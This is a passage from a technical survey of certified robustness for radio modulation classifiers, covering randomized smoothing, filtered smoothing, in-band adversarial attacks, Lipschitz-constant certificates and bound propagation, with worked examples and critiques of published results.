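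The standard procedure abstains whenever the bound on pA is at most 1/2, even if the other votes are spread over many classes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares this with a radius computed from separate bounds on pA and pB, which can be positive even when pA is below 1/2. With pA = 0.4 and pB = 0.2, this radius is 0.29σ, while the standard procedure abstains. The advantage is greatest at high noise levels, which spread the votes. A classifier with 11 modulations may benefit, but the maximum radius is still about 3.2σ, because unanimous votes contain no further information about the other classes.

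Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, bounds the difference between the two leading classes directly. The usual method computes a separate confidence bound for each class and splits the permitted error between them, which is wasteful when there are few votes. On CIFAR-10 images, the direct bound raised certified accuracy slightly at most margins, where the margin is Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), or twice the radius divided by σ. At a margin of 2.0, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 67.0%.

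Liang's gains at larger margins look implausibly large. The usual method certifies nothing at a margin of 3.0 or more, while the new one certifies 53.8% of images at every margin from 3.0 to 4.5. A margin of 4.5 is a radius of 2.25σ and requires pA to be at least 0.988 if there is only one rival class. At that probability, 100 votes are unanimous about 29% of the time, so if the comparison used 100 votes, as several others in the paper do, even a unanimous result could not establish that margin with high confidence. The calculation needs rechecking before a certifier relies on these larger radii.

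Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, avoid sampling for each new image. They first collect votes for a set of training images and train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote shares from the noise-free image. On separate calibration images, they compare the surrogate's predictions with sampled lower bounds and choose an offset c large enough to correct most overestimates. For a new image, one run of the surrogate replaces 10,000 runs of the base model. If the surrogate predicts a top share of q, the certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(q − c).

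On four image datasets, the surrogate certified almost as many images as sampling did. The largest gap was 0.84 percentage points, on CIFAR-100, where the surrogate certified 33.91% and sampling 34.75%. The surrogate saved more computation than its preparation required after 50,000 to 100,000 images. A receiver that classifies every 128-sample window at a million samples per second processes that many windows within 13 seconds. Methods that stop sampling early when the result is clear saved much less, still needing an average of 5,883 and 7,281 votes per image on CIFAR-10.

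These figures are less favourable for radio certification than they appear. They count every correctly classified image with a radius above zero, so they do not measure how many images keep a large radius. The offset c limits the radius to σΦ⁻¹(1 − c), which is 2.33σ for an offset of 0.01 and 1.64σ for 0.05. The main comparison also allowed both methods a total error probability of 0.25, far above the usual 0.001, although Park and colleagues also tested the surrogate at stricter levels, down to 0.01.

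The guarantee also requires new inputs to come from the same distribution as the calibration images. Park and colleagues recommend monitoring or recalibration if the distribution changes. An attacker changes it deliberately, and can design the perturbation so that the surrogate, which receives the attacked window, overestimates the vote. Sampling avoids this problem because its error probability of α holds for every fixed window, attacked or clean. A surrogate calibrated on clean windows could still quickly estimate a model's robustness on clean test data, but a receiver under attack could not rely on the surrogate's radii.

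## Using bandwidth limits to enlarge what is certified

Plain smoothing adds the same amount of noise to each of a window's 256 dimensions and certifies the same distance in every direction. But a radio transmitter confines most of its signal's energy to a narrow band of frequencies. In October 2024, Zhang and colleagues proposed Filtered Randomized Smoothing, which combines smoothing with a low-pass filter that weakens frequencies outside this band. If an attack puts much of its energy outside the band, the filter weakens the attack before it reaches the network.

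### Where signals and attacks put their energy

A discrete Fourier transform converts a window of 128 complex samples into 128 frequency components. Index 0 is the centre of the recorded band, and index 64 is the frequency furthest from it. Indices 65 to 127 mirror indices 63 to 1 on the other side of the centre, so k below means distance from the centre.

Zhang and colleagues compared clean signals from RML2016.10a, at an SNR of 18 dB, with perturbations from two standard attacks. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step in a direction that increases the network's loss, while projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps. The signals had most of their energy below frequency index 15, and the perturbations from both attacks extended over a wider range of frequencies.

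The filter is a Butterworth filter, whose energy gain at index k is

|H_k|² = 1 / (1 + (k/k_c)^(2m)),

where k_c is the cut-off index and m the order, here 2. It leaves low frequencies almost unchanged, halves the energy at the cut-off and weakens higher frequencies progressively. The published conference version by Zhang and colleagues lists its effect on each modulation at a cut-off of 5, much narrower than the one they later chose for the defence. Converted from decibels, some of the results are:

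| Modulation | Signal energy kept | Perturbation energy kept | Change in PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BPSK | 67% | 41% | −2.1 dB |
| QPSK | 69% | 46% | −1.8 dB |
| QAM16 | 69% | 56% | −0.9 dB |
| PAM4 | 68% | 66% | −0.1 dB |
| WBFM | 95% | 74% | −1.1 dB |
| AM-SSB | 10% | 50% | +6.8 dB |

These benefits are small. On average, the filter kept about 57% of the perturbation's energy, but it would keep only 9% of noise spread evenly over all frequencies. The attacks are therefore already concentrated near the signal's band, even though nothing in their design required this.

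For AM-SSB, the filter makes the perturbation stronger relative to the signal. The suspected defect in this class explains that measurement better than Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that a symmetric filter is unsuited to a modulation that occupies only one side of the centre frequency. A low-pass filter treats both sides equally, so it should pass a narrow signal on either side.

### Accuracy under the tested attacks

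Zhang and colleagues set the cut-off to 20 because it gave the highest accuracy under every attack they used to choose it. Applying the filter in both training and testing worked better than in only one of them. Combining filtering with added noise raised accuracy by an average of 19.37% under FGSM and 18.21% under PGD. Adversarial training and training on noisy windows also helped against weak attacks but lost their effect against stronger ones, while the filtered classifier kept much of its advantage.

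These gains carry no guarantee, and it is unclear how much of them comes from removing the perturbation. In the paper's measurements, the signal and the perturbation lose similar shares of their energy once the cut-off exceeds 15, so a filter at 20 should barely change the PSR. Retraining may account for part of the gain. Part may also come from weaker attacks, if the attacker computed the perturbations for the unfiltered network. The paper does not say whether the attacks took the filter into account.

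### Noise first, then the filter

Zhang and colleagues prove a separate theorem for each order in which the receiver can filter and add noise. In post-smoothing filtering, the receiver adds noise to the window, filters each noisy copy and passes the result to the network. The votes come from f(F(x + ε)), where x is the window, ε the noise, F the filter and f the network.

The smoothing theorem holds for any base model, so it also holds for the filter and network combined, f′(z) = f(F(z)), with the same radius formula. The filter can therefore increase the radius only by making the votes more one-sided. If it raised pA from 0.90 to 0.99, the radius would grow from 1.28σ to 2.33σ, or by 5.2 dB. The filter does not change the maximum radius that a given number of votes can certify.

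With a cut-off of 20, the filter passes 34% of the energy of noise spread evenly across frequencies. If noise at every frequency reduces the network's accuracy equally, the receiver could use a σ 1.7 times as large without increasing the noise energy that reaches the network, which would raise the radius by roughly 4.6 dB. But the first layer of a convolutional network is itself a set of filters, and training on noisy windows may already have made it suppress frequencies without signal. In that case, adding the filter would hardly change pA.

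### The filter first, then noise

In pre-smoothing filtering, the receiver filters the window once and adds noise to the result. Let g be the smoothed classifier that receives the filtered window, and R its radius around F(x). The filter's Lipschitz constant L is the greatest factor by which it can enlarge the distance between two windows. For any perturbation,

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂.

If ‖δ‖₂ is less than R/L, the filtered window moves by less than R and g's decision does not change. The certified radius at the receiver's input is therefore R/L, which proves the second theorem.

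For a linear filter, F(x + δ) − F(x) equals F(δ), and its energy is

‖F(δ)‖₂² = (1/128) Σ |H_k|² |D_k|²,

where D_k are the frequency components of δ. This sum is largest for a given ‖δ‖₂ when all the energy sits where the gain is highest, so L is the highest gain. (The formula assumes a filter that treats the window as circular. One that starts from rest at the first sample can't have a larger L.) The Butterworth filter has its highest gain, 1, at the centre frequency. Thus L = 1 and the radius is still R.

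A filter with a smaller gain increases the radius R/L but also lowers the SNR. A filter that halves the amplitude at every frequency has L = 1/2 and doubles the radius. It also halves the signal while the added noise stays the same, so the network has to work at an SNR 6 dB lower. Doubling σ without any filter would have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues note that a smaller Lipschitz constant often reduces certified accuracy.

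### The certified region is larger than the ball

The second theorem gives away information when it replaces ‖F(δ)‖₂ by its upper bound L‖δ‖₂. The smoothed classifier keeps its decision whenever the filtered perturbation is shorter than R, so the full certified region is

C = { δ : ‖F(δ)‖₂ < R }.

This region is an ellipsoid. It contains the ball of radius R and extends beyond it wherever the filter weakens the perturbation. With a cut-off of 20, the longest certified perturbation at a single frequency is:

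| Index k | Limit on ‖δ‖₂ | Gain over the ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 R | 0 dB |
| 10 | 1.03 R | 0.3 dB |
| 20 | 1.41 R | 3.0 dB |
| 40 | 4.12 R | 12.3 dB |
| 64 | 10.3 R | 20.2 dB |

If the ball covers perturbations up to a PSR of −30 dB, the same certificate covers a perturbation at index 64 up to −9.8 dB. The limit is still −30 dB near the centre, and it is −25.4 dB for a perturbation spread evenly over all frequencies.

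The ellipsoid has about 10^113 times the volume of the ball. This increase is a poor measure of security, because an attacker can choose a direction in which the region has not grown. The distinction between radius and region also matters without a filter. *Higher-Order Certification For Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out that smoothing can yield nearly optimal radii and still certify only a tiny part of the region that could be proven safe.

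To use the larger region, an engineer has to check what happens to the signal before the filter. Clipping in the receiver's converter doesn't invalidate a certificate for a Euclidean ball, but it can invalidate one for the filtered region, because clipping a strong signal creates new frequencies, some of which may fall inside the band. Any rescaling of the window should also come after the filter, because otherwise a strong perturbation outside the band shrinks the wanted signal, and the filter cannot undo that.

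The output of a filter that runs continuously also depends on earlier samples. If the receiver filters the whole recording before cutting it into windows, the attacker's signal from just before a window affects that window, so δ has to include those samples.

The proof gives the larger region only if the filter comes before the noise. If the noise comes first, the smoothing theorem must cover any base model, including one that amplifies the weakened frequencies back to full strength. Such a model could exist because the Butterworth filter reduces these frequencies without erasing them, so the proof gives only the ball. A receiver can combine both advantages by filtering the window, adding noise and filtering the noisy copies again. The region C then applies with the pA obtained using the second filter.

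### Which radii the paper can have certified

Zhang and colleagues certified windows with 10,000 votes, α = 0.001 and σ = 0.001. They call σ the standard deviation in their theorem but refer to 0.001 as the "noise variance" in the experiments. When they define certified accuracy, they name radii "such as 0.01, 0.02". The two meanings of 0.001 lead to very different results:

| | 0.001 is the standard deviation | 0.001 is the variance |
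|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Largest radius from 10,000 votes | 0.0032 | 0.101 |
| Certified accuracy at 0.01 | Zero for every model | Can be positive |
| Noise energy relative to a window of norm 0.088 | −14.8 dB | +15.2 dB |

The radii in the definition favour the variance. With a standard deviation of 0.032, a radius of 0.01 requires only a pA of 0.62.

The strength of the noise is evidence against it. The added noise would have 33 times the energy of the window, and even after filtering, the network would operate at an SNR of roughly −11 dB, where classifiers on this dataset do poorly. The largest possible radius would also exceed the norm of a typical window. These problems disappear if the windows have norm 1, but the paper's measurements of attack strength contradict that scaling, so the certification code would have had to scale its windows differently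 from those used in the attack measurements.

The training budgets of the adversarially trained models in the certification experiment, 0.001 and 0.003, are another clue. They make sense for a comparison that ends at 0.0032, but much less sense for one that extends to 0.1. The standard deviation is therefore the more likely reading, and 0.01 and 0.02 are probably examples that illustrate the definition.

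The paper plots certified accuracy but does not tabulate it. If the curves show certified accuracy above zero at any radius beyond 0.0032, the standard deviation cannot be 0.001. The standard deviation matters because a radius of 0.02 corresponds to a PSR of −12.9 dB, enough to cover many of the paper's own attacks, while 0.0032 corresponds to only −28.8 dB. Without the authors' code or confirmation, only the radius of 0.0032 is safe to rely on.

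It is also unclear whether filtering improved certified accuracy. The paper's introduction and conclusion state that Filtered Randomized Smoothing achieves higher certified accuracy than plain smoothing, but its discussion of the results states that plain smoothing "consistently outperforms other models" and that the filtered version beats the adversarially trained ones. The filtered version in this comparison adds noise before filtering. The paper reports no certified accuracy for filtering first, which is the order that enlarges the certified region.

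### Attacks inside the signal's band

The main objection to filtering as a defence is that an attacker can avoid the frequencies that the filter removes. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Channel-Robust Class-Universal Spectrum-Focused Frequency Adversarial Attacks on Modulated Classification Models*, built an attack that does this. They did so to hide the attack, because energy outside the signal's band is easy to see in a plot of the spectrum. An attacker may therefore stay inside the band even if the receiver has no filter.

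The attack optimises the perturbation's frequency components instead of its samples. It starts with random values at the centre frequency and the 15 indices on either side, and sets all the others to zero. An inverse Fourier transform turns these values into a waveform. The attacker limits the waveform's amplitude, adds it to the window, computes how each frequency component affects the network's confidence in the correct label, changes the components by a small step and repeats. Limiting the amplitude puts some energy back outside the band, but usually very little, according to the paper.

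They tested the attack on RML2016.10a with their own network, DeepModNet. At the same perturbation strength, accuracy over all SNRs fell as follows:

| Attack | Steps | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| In-band | 40 | 36.2% |
| In-band | 100 | 15.9% |
| In-band | 120 | 14.2% |
| PGD, all frequencies | 10 | 20.4% |
| PGD, all frequencies | 30 | 17.7% |

Random guessing among 11 modulations would give 9.1% accuracy. The attack needed more steps than PGD but did at least as much damage, even though it was confined to 31 of 128 frequencies. At SNRs above 10 dB, the two were about equally effective. The attack was less effective against networks it had not been designed for, which still classified between 26% and 41% of windows correctly, but a certificate has to hold against an attacker who knows the network.

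If the perturbation strength of 0.1 is a limit on each coordinate and the windows have the scale inferred for the raw dataset, the perturbation could be more than ten times as large as the signal. Zhang, Fu and colleagues do not state how they scaled the data. Their result is good evidence that an in-band attack can match a full-band one at equal strength, but it does not show how little power an in-band attack needs.

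The Butterworth filter with a cut-off of 20 would hardly affect such an attack. A perturbation spread evenly over those 31 frequencies loses 6% of its energy, so the certified region extends only 0.3 dB beyond the ball in that direction. An ordinary Euclidean attack that follows the gradient computed through the filter will put most of its energy inside the band, because the filter weakens the gradient at exactly the frequencies that it weakens in the signal.

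The filtered region is useful against strong interference at neighbouring frequencies, whether deliberate or not. The certifier still needs a large R against an attacker who transmits in the signal's own band.

### Adding noise only where the attacker can act

Filtering makes some directions harmless. Another approach adds noise only in the directions that the attacker can use. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, July 2026) applies this approach to computer networks. The classifier receives a list of features that describe a connection and decides whether it is an attack. Li adds noise only to the features that a remote attacker controls directly, such as the size of the packets it sends, and not to others, such as the number of bytes that the server returns.

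The proof applies the smoothing theorem within V, the lower-dimensional space of directions the attacker can control. The half-space argument still holds because the noise and the perturbation δ both lie in V and all other coordinates stay fixed. The smoothed classifier therefore keeps its decision for every δ in V with ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(pA). The guarantee does not cover perturbations with any component outside V, however small.

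Li tested two 8-billion-parameter language models on three datasets, with 200 votes per connection. In the CIC-IDS-2018 dataset, the attacker controls 14 of 25 features. At a radius of 0.05, one model had a certified accuracy of 76% when the noise affected only those 14 features and 4% when it affected all 25. Most of this gap came from abstentions, which rose from 8% to 68%.

That comparison overstates the method's advantage, because Li had trained the model on noise in only the 14 features. A model trained with noise in all 25 reached 57%, which reduces the advantage from 72 points to 19. For the other language model, the advantage was 4 points. On a second dataset, HIKARI-2021, full noise did better for one model, with 99% against 82%. Li also tested the models trained on full noise with noise in randomly chosen features only. The average over all datasets was 72%, compared with 70% for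 the controllable features.

So the choice of features did not make the classifier more stable on average, but it does determine which attacks the certificate covers. A certificate for randomly chosen features is of no use against an attacker who controls different ones. Training had a larger effect on certified accuracy. Models trained without noise had certified accuracies of 14% to 57% on these two datasets, even with noise restricted to the controllable features. On the third dataset, RT-IoT2022, doubling the number of noisy training copies raised one model's certified accuracy from 4% to 76%.

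### What a radio version would require

No published work appears to have tested this method on radio signals. The first step in adapting it is to find a space V that contains the attacker's perturbation after it passes through any channel in the threat model. A frequency band is a natural candidate, because delays and echoes change the strength and phase of each frequency without creating new ones. The band has to be widened by the largest carrier offset the attacker might have.

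A band limit still does not confine the perturbation exactly. Cutting a continuous waveform into windows spreads the energy at each frequency into neighbouring frequencies. For example, a tone halfway between indices 14 and 15 puts about 10% of its energy outside a band that ends at index 15. The attacker's transmitter also leaks some power, and a spectral mask limits this leakage only if it is enforced.

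One remedy is to add weaker noise outside the band. Let σ₁ be the standard deviation inside the band and σ₂ outside it, and split the perturbation into the parts δ₁ and δ₂. Dividing each frequency component by its own noise level makes the noise uniform again, so the smoothing theorem applies and covers every perturbation with

‖δ₁‖₂²/σ₁² + ‖δ₂‖₂²/σ₂² < (Φ⁻¹(pA))².

As σ₂ approaches zero, the certificate tolerates less leakage. Li tried a similar mixture, with a fifth of the main noise level on the other features, and certified accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points. A little protection against leakage may therefore be possible with almost no loss of certified accuracy, though this has to be measured for a radio classifier.

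A radio receiver can delete the uncontrollable directions, which a network monitor may be unable to do. If the receiver sets all frequency components beyond index 15 to zero and adds noise only to the remaining 31, the certificate covers every δ whose in-band part is shorter than R. The out-of-band part can have any strength that does not overload the receiver, so the engineer no longer has to assume anything about the attacker's bandwidth. Because the noise now occupies 62 real dimensions instead of 256, the certified perturbation at the largest radius that 10,000 votes can certify is 7.8 dB weaker than the added noise, compared with 14 dB for plain smoothing. The radius grows only if the network can tolerate stronger in-band noise after the other components are removed.

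The savings would be greater for an attacker confined to a small part of the signal's band, for instance by a fixed filter in a hijacked device. If V contains only five frequency components, it has ten real dimensions, and the certified perturbation can be as strong as the added noise. But designers should first test the model with those five components deleted. If it still classifies the modulation correctly, deleting them protects against this attacker without any added noise.

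Limits on transmission time are harder to use. An attacker who can transmit for only 20 samples controls few directions for any given starting point, but the burst can begin anywhere in the window. The perturbations from all possible starting points together span the whole window, so V again has all 256 dimensions, and the restricted noise is the same as in plain smoothing.

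## Certified bounds without random sampling

Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box and estimates its stability from its votes on noisy copies of the input. If the network's weights are known, a bound can be calculated from them instead. One method bounds how fast the scores can change anywhere, which gives a radius for every window. Another, called bound propagation, tracks a chosen set of perturbations through the network layer by layer. Both methods certify the original network without added noise, and their bounds have no error probability.

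### From layer norms to a radius

Let F(x) be the list of scores that the network assigns to the classes, and L a Lipschitz constant of F. Adding δ to the window moves the list of scores by at most L‖δ‖₂. The gap between two scores shrinks fastest when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. Each then changes by L‖δ‖₂/√2, so the gap shrinks by √2 L‖δ‖₂. The leading class therefore stays ahead for every perturbation shorter than

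R = margin / (√2 L),

where the margin is the highest score minus the second highest. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such certificates, also give the formula for other norms. For the maximum norm, 2 replaces √2, and L must refer to that norm too.

The simplest way to find L is to multiply the layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W, the constant is the spectral norm of W, the greatest factor by which W can lengthen a vector. ReLU, the common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, never moves two numbers further apart, so its constant is 1.

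Consider a toy classifier that assigns a single I/Q sample to class A or B, with the scores

F_A = ReLU(I + Q) and F_B = ReLU(I − Q).

The classifier's matrix lengthens every vector by √2, so L = √2. At I = 0.4 and Q = 0.3, the scores are 0.7 and 0.1, so the margin is 0.6 and the certified radius is R = 0.6/(√2 × √2) = 0.3. This radius is exact, because lowering Q by 0.3 makes the scores equal.

Real networks have much larger constants. If four layers have norms of 10, 5, 5 and 2, then L = 500 and a margin of 4 gives R = 0.0057. For a window of norm 0.088, this is a PSR of about −24 dB. Multiplying the last layer by ten would raise the margin to 40 and L to 5,000, leaving the radius unchanged. Robustness therefore cannot be judged from the margin without knowing L.

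*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) uses a separate constant for each pair of classes. Each constant is the product of the norms of all layers but the last, multiplied by the length of the difference between the last layer's rows for the two classes. This length is at most √2 times the last layer's norm, so the radius is never smaller than one computed using that upper limit. It can be much larger if the nearest competing class has a row similar to the predicted class's, as might happen with QAM16 and QAM64.

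### Making the constant small and correct

The product of layer norms often greatly overestimates the true constant. Suppose one layer multiplies I by 10 and Q by 0.1, and the next does the opposite. Together they leave the sample unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 100.

Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* that computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for shallow ReLU networks. They build on LipSDP, which finds a tighter bound than the product of the layers' spectral norms by treating all layers together in one convex optimisation problem. The computation needed to solve this problem grows with the cube of the number of neurons. One of their theorems splits the problem into separate layers, but the solution for each layer is its squared spectral norm,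 so multiplying the solutions just gives the square of the product of the spectral norms.

The usual remedy is to train a network whose layers each have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A penalty during training can push the weight matrices towards orthogonal ones, which preserve length, but it enforces the limit only approximately. Other methods compute each matrix from unconstrained parameters using a formula that guarantees the limit, or restrict the optimiser to orthogonal matrices. As with the low-pass filter, the constant of a circular convolution with one channel is its highest gain. With several channels, each frequency has its own small matrix, whose norm must be at most 1.

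A network with a small Lipschitz constant L can still have certified radii close to zero, so training also has to enlarge the margins. A common loss function penalises every window whose margin is below √2 Lε, where ε is the desired radius. To certify −20 dB for a window of norm 0.088, a network with L = 1 needs a margin of only 0.012. The standard cross-entropy loss would treat scores this close as practically equal. The trainer should therefore multiply the scores by a large constant when computing the loss. This scaling does not affect the certificate.

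These methods don't work for standard transformer networks. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so the layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer, even with modified attention, that anyone has certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

The calculated constant must also be a true upper bound. Power iteration, a common way to estimate a spectral norm, approaches it from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the radius too large. Tobler and colleagues also found programming errors in a published certifier. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which hardly changed its behaviour. The certifier then reported that the model was correct and robust on 98.42% of 10,000 test images at a radius of 1.58.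 Tobler and colleagues found perturbations within that radius that changed the model's decision on 8,682 of the certified images.

### Complex-valued networks

Some neural networks for radio signals calculate with complex numbers instead of separate rows for I and Q. Gopalakrishnan, Cekic and Madhow used them in *Robust Wireless Fingerprinting via Complex-Valued Neural Networks* (2019) to identify transmitters of Wi-Fi and of ADS-B, the position signals that aircraft broadcast. Training with added noise improved the networks' performance, but this does not prove a certified radius.

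A complex weight w = u + jv turns a sample into

I′ = uI − vQ and Q′ = vI + uQ.

Multiplying a sample by a complex weight w mixes I and Q, but only by scaling the sample's magnitude by |w| and shifting its phase. A real-valued layer could use four unrelated weights here instead of two. The spectral norm of a complex matrix equals that of the corresponding real matrix with twice as many rows and columns, so the product of layer norms and the formula for R remain valid.

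Neacșu, Ciubotaru and colleagues, in *Design of Robust Complex-Valued Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, distinguish two kinds of activation function for complex-valued networks. A split activation acts on the real and imaginary parts separately, for example by applying ReLU to each. A joint activation multiplies the complex number by a factor that depends only on its magnitude, as in ζ/(1 + |ζ|). Both kinds can have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

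Joint activations have another advantage for radio, because rotating their input rotates their output by the same angle. Suppose a network uses only complex weights and joint activations, has no constant terms and computes its class scores from the magnitudes of its final outputs. Rotating every sample in a window by the same angle then cannot change its decision. The certified region would include a ball of radius R around every rotated copy of the window. A split ReLU lacks this symmetry because it leaves 1 unchanged but turns −1, which is 1 rotated by 180°, into 0.

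The product of norms is harder to improve on for complex-valued networks than for real-valued ones. A tighter bound for a real-valued network takes the worst case over a finite number of ways the activations can scale a small change. When the network is complex-valued, each scaling factor can lie anywhere on a circle, so there are infinitely many cases. Neacșu and colleagues avoid this search by allowing only non-negative weights combined with certain phase rotations. The Lipschitz constant is then the norm of the product of the non-negative matrices. In the example with factors of 10 and 0.1, this gives the correct value of 1 instead of 100.

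They tested the design by removing noise from music recordings and measured the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is higher when the output is closer to the original. With one joint activation, an unconstrained network reached 30.2 dB without an attack and 22.1 dB under attack. Limiting the constant to 0.93 changed these figures to 29.0 dB and 28.7 dB. With a split ReLU, the constrained network reached 27.6 dB without an attack and 25.4 dB under attack. All the results under attack come from one gradient-based attack. A denoiser also makes no class decision that could be certified.

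Neacșu (2023), in *Robust Deep Learning Methods Inspired by Signal Processing Algorithms*, measured how much accuracy a classifier loses when its Lipschitz constant is kept small. Real-valued networks with non-negative weights were trained to recognise seven hand gestures from muscle signals. The best training method reached 90% accuracy with a constant of 0.82 and 95% with 0.95, while a conventional network reached 99.78%. The least effective constrained method reached 95% only with a constant of 3.5 × 10⁸. These constants apply to 64 statistics calculated from each window of the signal. A certified radius for the raw signal would also require a Lipschitz constant for that calculation, and the same is true for a radio classifier that uses hand-designed features.

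### Intervals and straight lines

Bound propagation starts from a set of inputs instead of a global constant. In the toy classifier, suppose the attacker can change each coordinate of the sample (0.4, 0.3) by up to 0.2. Then I lies between 0.2 and 0.6, and Q between 0.1 and 0.5. A positive weight carries the lower limit of its input to the lower limit of the result, and a negative weight swaps the limits:

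I + Q ∈ [0.2 + 0.1, 0.6 + 0.5] = [0.3, 1.1]

I − Q ∈ [0.2 − 0.5, 0.6 − 0.1] = [−0.3, 0.5].

ReLU replaces the negative limit with zero, so F_A lies in [0.3, 1.1] and F_B in [0, 0.5]. The lowest possible F_A minus the highest possible F_B is −0.2, so the proof fails.

In fact, F_A exceeds F_B by at least 0.2 throughout this set. The interval method combined the lowest F_A, which requires I = 0.2, with the highest F_B, which requires I = 0.6, because it did not account for both scores depending on the same I and Q.

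Linear relaxation keeps this information by enclosing each activation between straight lines. If z can range from a negative value l to a positive value u, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

for any α between 0 and 1. With l = −0.3 and u = 0.5, this gives F_B ≤ 0.625(I − Q) + 0.1875. The value I + Q is always positive here, so F_A = I + Q exactly. Subtracting gives

F_A − F_B ≥ 0.375I + 1.625Q − 0.1875.

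The right-hand side is smallest at I = 0.2 and Q = 0.1, where it is 0.05. The difference stays positive, which proves that the decision cannot change. The Lipschitz constant also proves it in this case, since no point of the square is more than 0.283 from the centre:

| Method | Proven lower bound on F_A − F_B |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.20 |
| Lipschitz constant | 0.03 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.05 |
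| True minimum | 0.20 |

In a deeper network, the program substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until the bound depends only on the input. The DeepPoly algorithm chooses α by a fixed rule, while α-CROWN adjusts α to tighten the final bound. For a Euclidean ball, the program evaluates the final line at the centre and subtracts the ball's radius times the length of the line's coefficient vector.

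Each run tests one perturbation size, so the certifier finds a radius by repeating the test with larger or smaller sizes. If the proof fails, the decision may still be stable. Complete verifiers can settle such cases, but in the worst case their running time grows too quickly for large networks.

### A verified image decoder

Le, Duong and colleagues (October 2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, applied bound propagation to a radio receiver that reconstructs images. A network at the transmitter turns each image into k complex symbols, and a decoder network at the receiver turns the received symbols back into an image. They proved an upper bound on the average error per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, that holds for all received symbols within a given region.

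The region describes receiver noise and imperfect phase correction. The result does not define an attacker or certify a classifier. Its bound would also hold for a designed perturbation inside the region, but an attacker could go outside it.

Even ordinary noise often falls outside the region. Le and colleagues allow each real or imaginary part to change by up to a chosen number of noise standard deviations, such as three. The noise on any one part stays within three standard deviations 99.7% of the time, but the largest decoder receives 256 symbols, which have 512 real and imaginary parts. The noise on all 512 stays within that limit in only about 25% of transmissions. Raising this to 99.7% would require a limit of slightly more than 4.5 standard deviations.

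Existing verification tools could not handle the decoder's PReLU layers or the layers that enlarge the image. PReLU multiplies negative inputs by a learned slope instead of setting them to zero, as ReLU does. Replacing it with ReLU lowered the PSNR by 1.8 to 2.2 dB, so the researchers kept PReLU and derived straight-line bounds for it. They replaced the enlarging layers with a restricted version that the tools support, which changed the PSNR by at most 0.35 dB.

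With ordinary training, the error bound proved for the largest decoder, which has 143,400 parameters, was useless because it exceeded 1 at every SNR from 10 to 30 dB, and the error itself cannot exceed 1. Le and colleagues then retrained the decoder with a penalty on the product of its layer constants. The Lipschitz constant fell from 215.6 to 25.5, and the error bound fell to 0.85 at 10 dB and 0.08 at 30 dB, but PSNR also fell by 2.0 dB. For the smallest decoder at 30 dB, the same training lowered PSNR by 0.7 dB and left the bound at about 0.10.

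They estimated the layer norms with ten steps of power iteration, so the true product may be slightly above 25.5. The error bounds remain valid because they come from linear relaxation of the trained weights. The Lipschitz constant alone would give a much weaker guarantee, since three standard deviations of noise at 30 dB could then add a root-mean-square error of up to 0.70 per pixel.

### Representing a shared phase rotation

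After the receiver corrects for the channel, a small phase error remains. Le and colleagues assume it rotates all symbols by the same unknown angle θ, up to a maximum θ_max. The standard approach gives the real and imaginary parts of each symbol s_i their own intervals, with a half-width of 2 sin(θ_max/2)|s_i|. The verifier then has to cover cases where one symbol rotates forwards while its neighbour rotates backwards, which cannot happen if all symbols rotate by the same angle.

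Le and colleagues instead use the common factor h = e^(jθ) as the verifier's input. It has only two real coordinates, with the limits

cos θ_max ≤ Re h ≤ 1 and −sin θ_max ≤ Im h ≤ sin θ_max.

An extra first layer multiplies h by each symbol. The symbols are fixed for a given image, so this layer is linear in h and bound propagation handles it exactly. The noise remains a separate input with its own intervals.

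Suppose two symbols both equal 1, and a neuron subtracts their imaginary parts. If the phase error can reach 10 degrees, separate intervals allow a difference of up to 0.35. With a shared h, both imaginary parts are Im h, so the difference is always zero. The limits on h still include some impossible values, whose magnitude differs from 1 by up to 1.5%, but the number of coordinates no longer grows with the number of symbols.

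For the smallest decoder at 20 dB, increasing the maximum phase error from 0 to 10 degrees raised the error bound from 0.32 to 0.52 with separate intervals, but only to 0.33 with the shared rotation. Le and colleagues also counted the cases they could certify for the largest decoder at 10 degrees. They combined ten images, five SNRs and seven error thresholds, which gives 350 cases:

| Training | Separate intervals | Shared rotation |
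|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 0 |
| With a penalty on the Lipschitz constant | 19 | 192 |

The cases overlap because each of the 50 bounds counts once for every threshold it meets. The thresholds are also loose, since even the strictest, 0.25, allows an average error of a quarter of the full brightness range.

This approach matters for radio threat models because many channel effects have few degrees of freedom. A 10-degree rotation has a PSR of −15.2 dB, so a Euclidean certificate would have to cover all perturbations of that strength, while a structured certificate only has to cover the rotations. A structured certificate could therefore address a transmitter that rotates its own signal, since error vector magnitude limits do not restrict such rotations.

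The idea extends to some attacks from a separate transmitter. If the attacker repeats one known waveform, its contribution to the received signal is linear in the strengths of its echoes, so the verifier could cover many channels with a few inputs. Carrier offsets would need further relaxation because their effect is not linear. An attacker who can freely choose the waveform has many more degrees of freedom, although a band limit would reduce them. With such a limit, the inputs would be the frequency components within the band, and the first layer would convert them into samples.

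### Testing the bound with real radios

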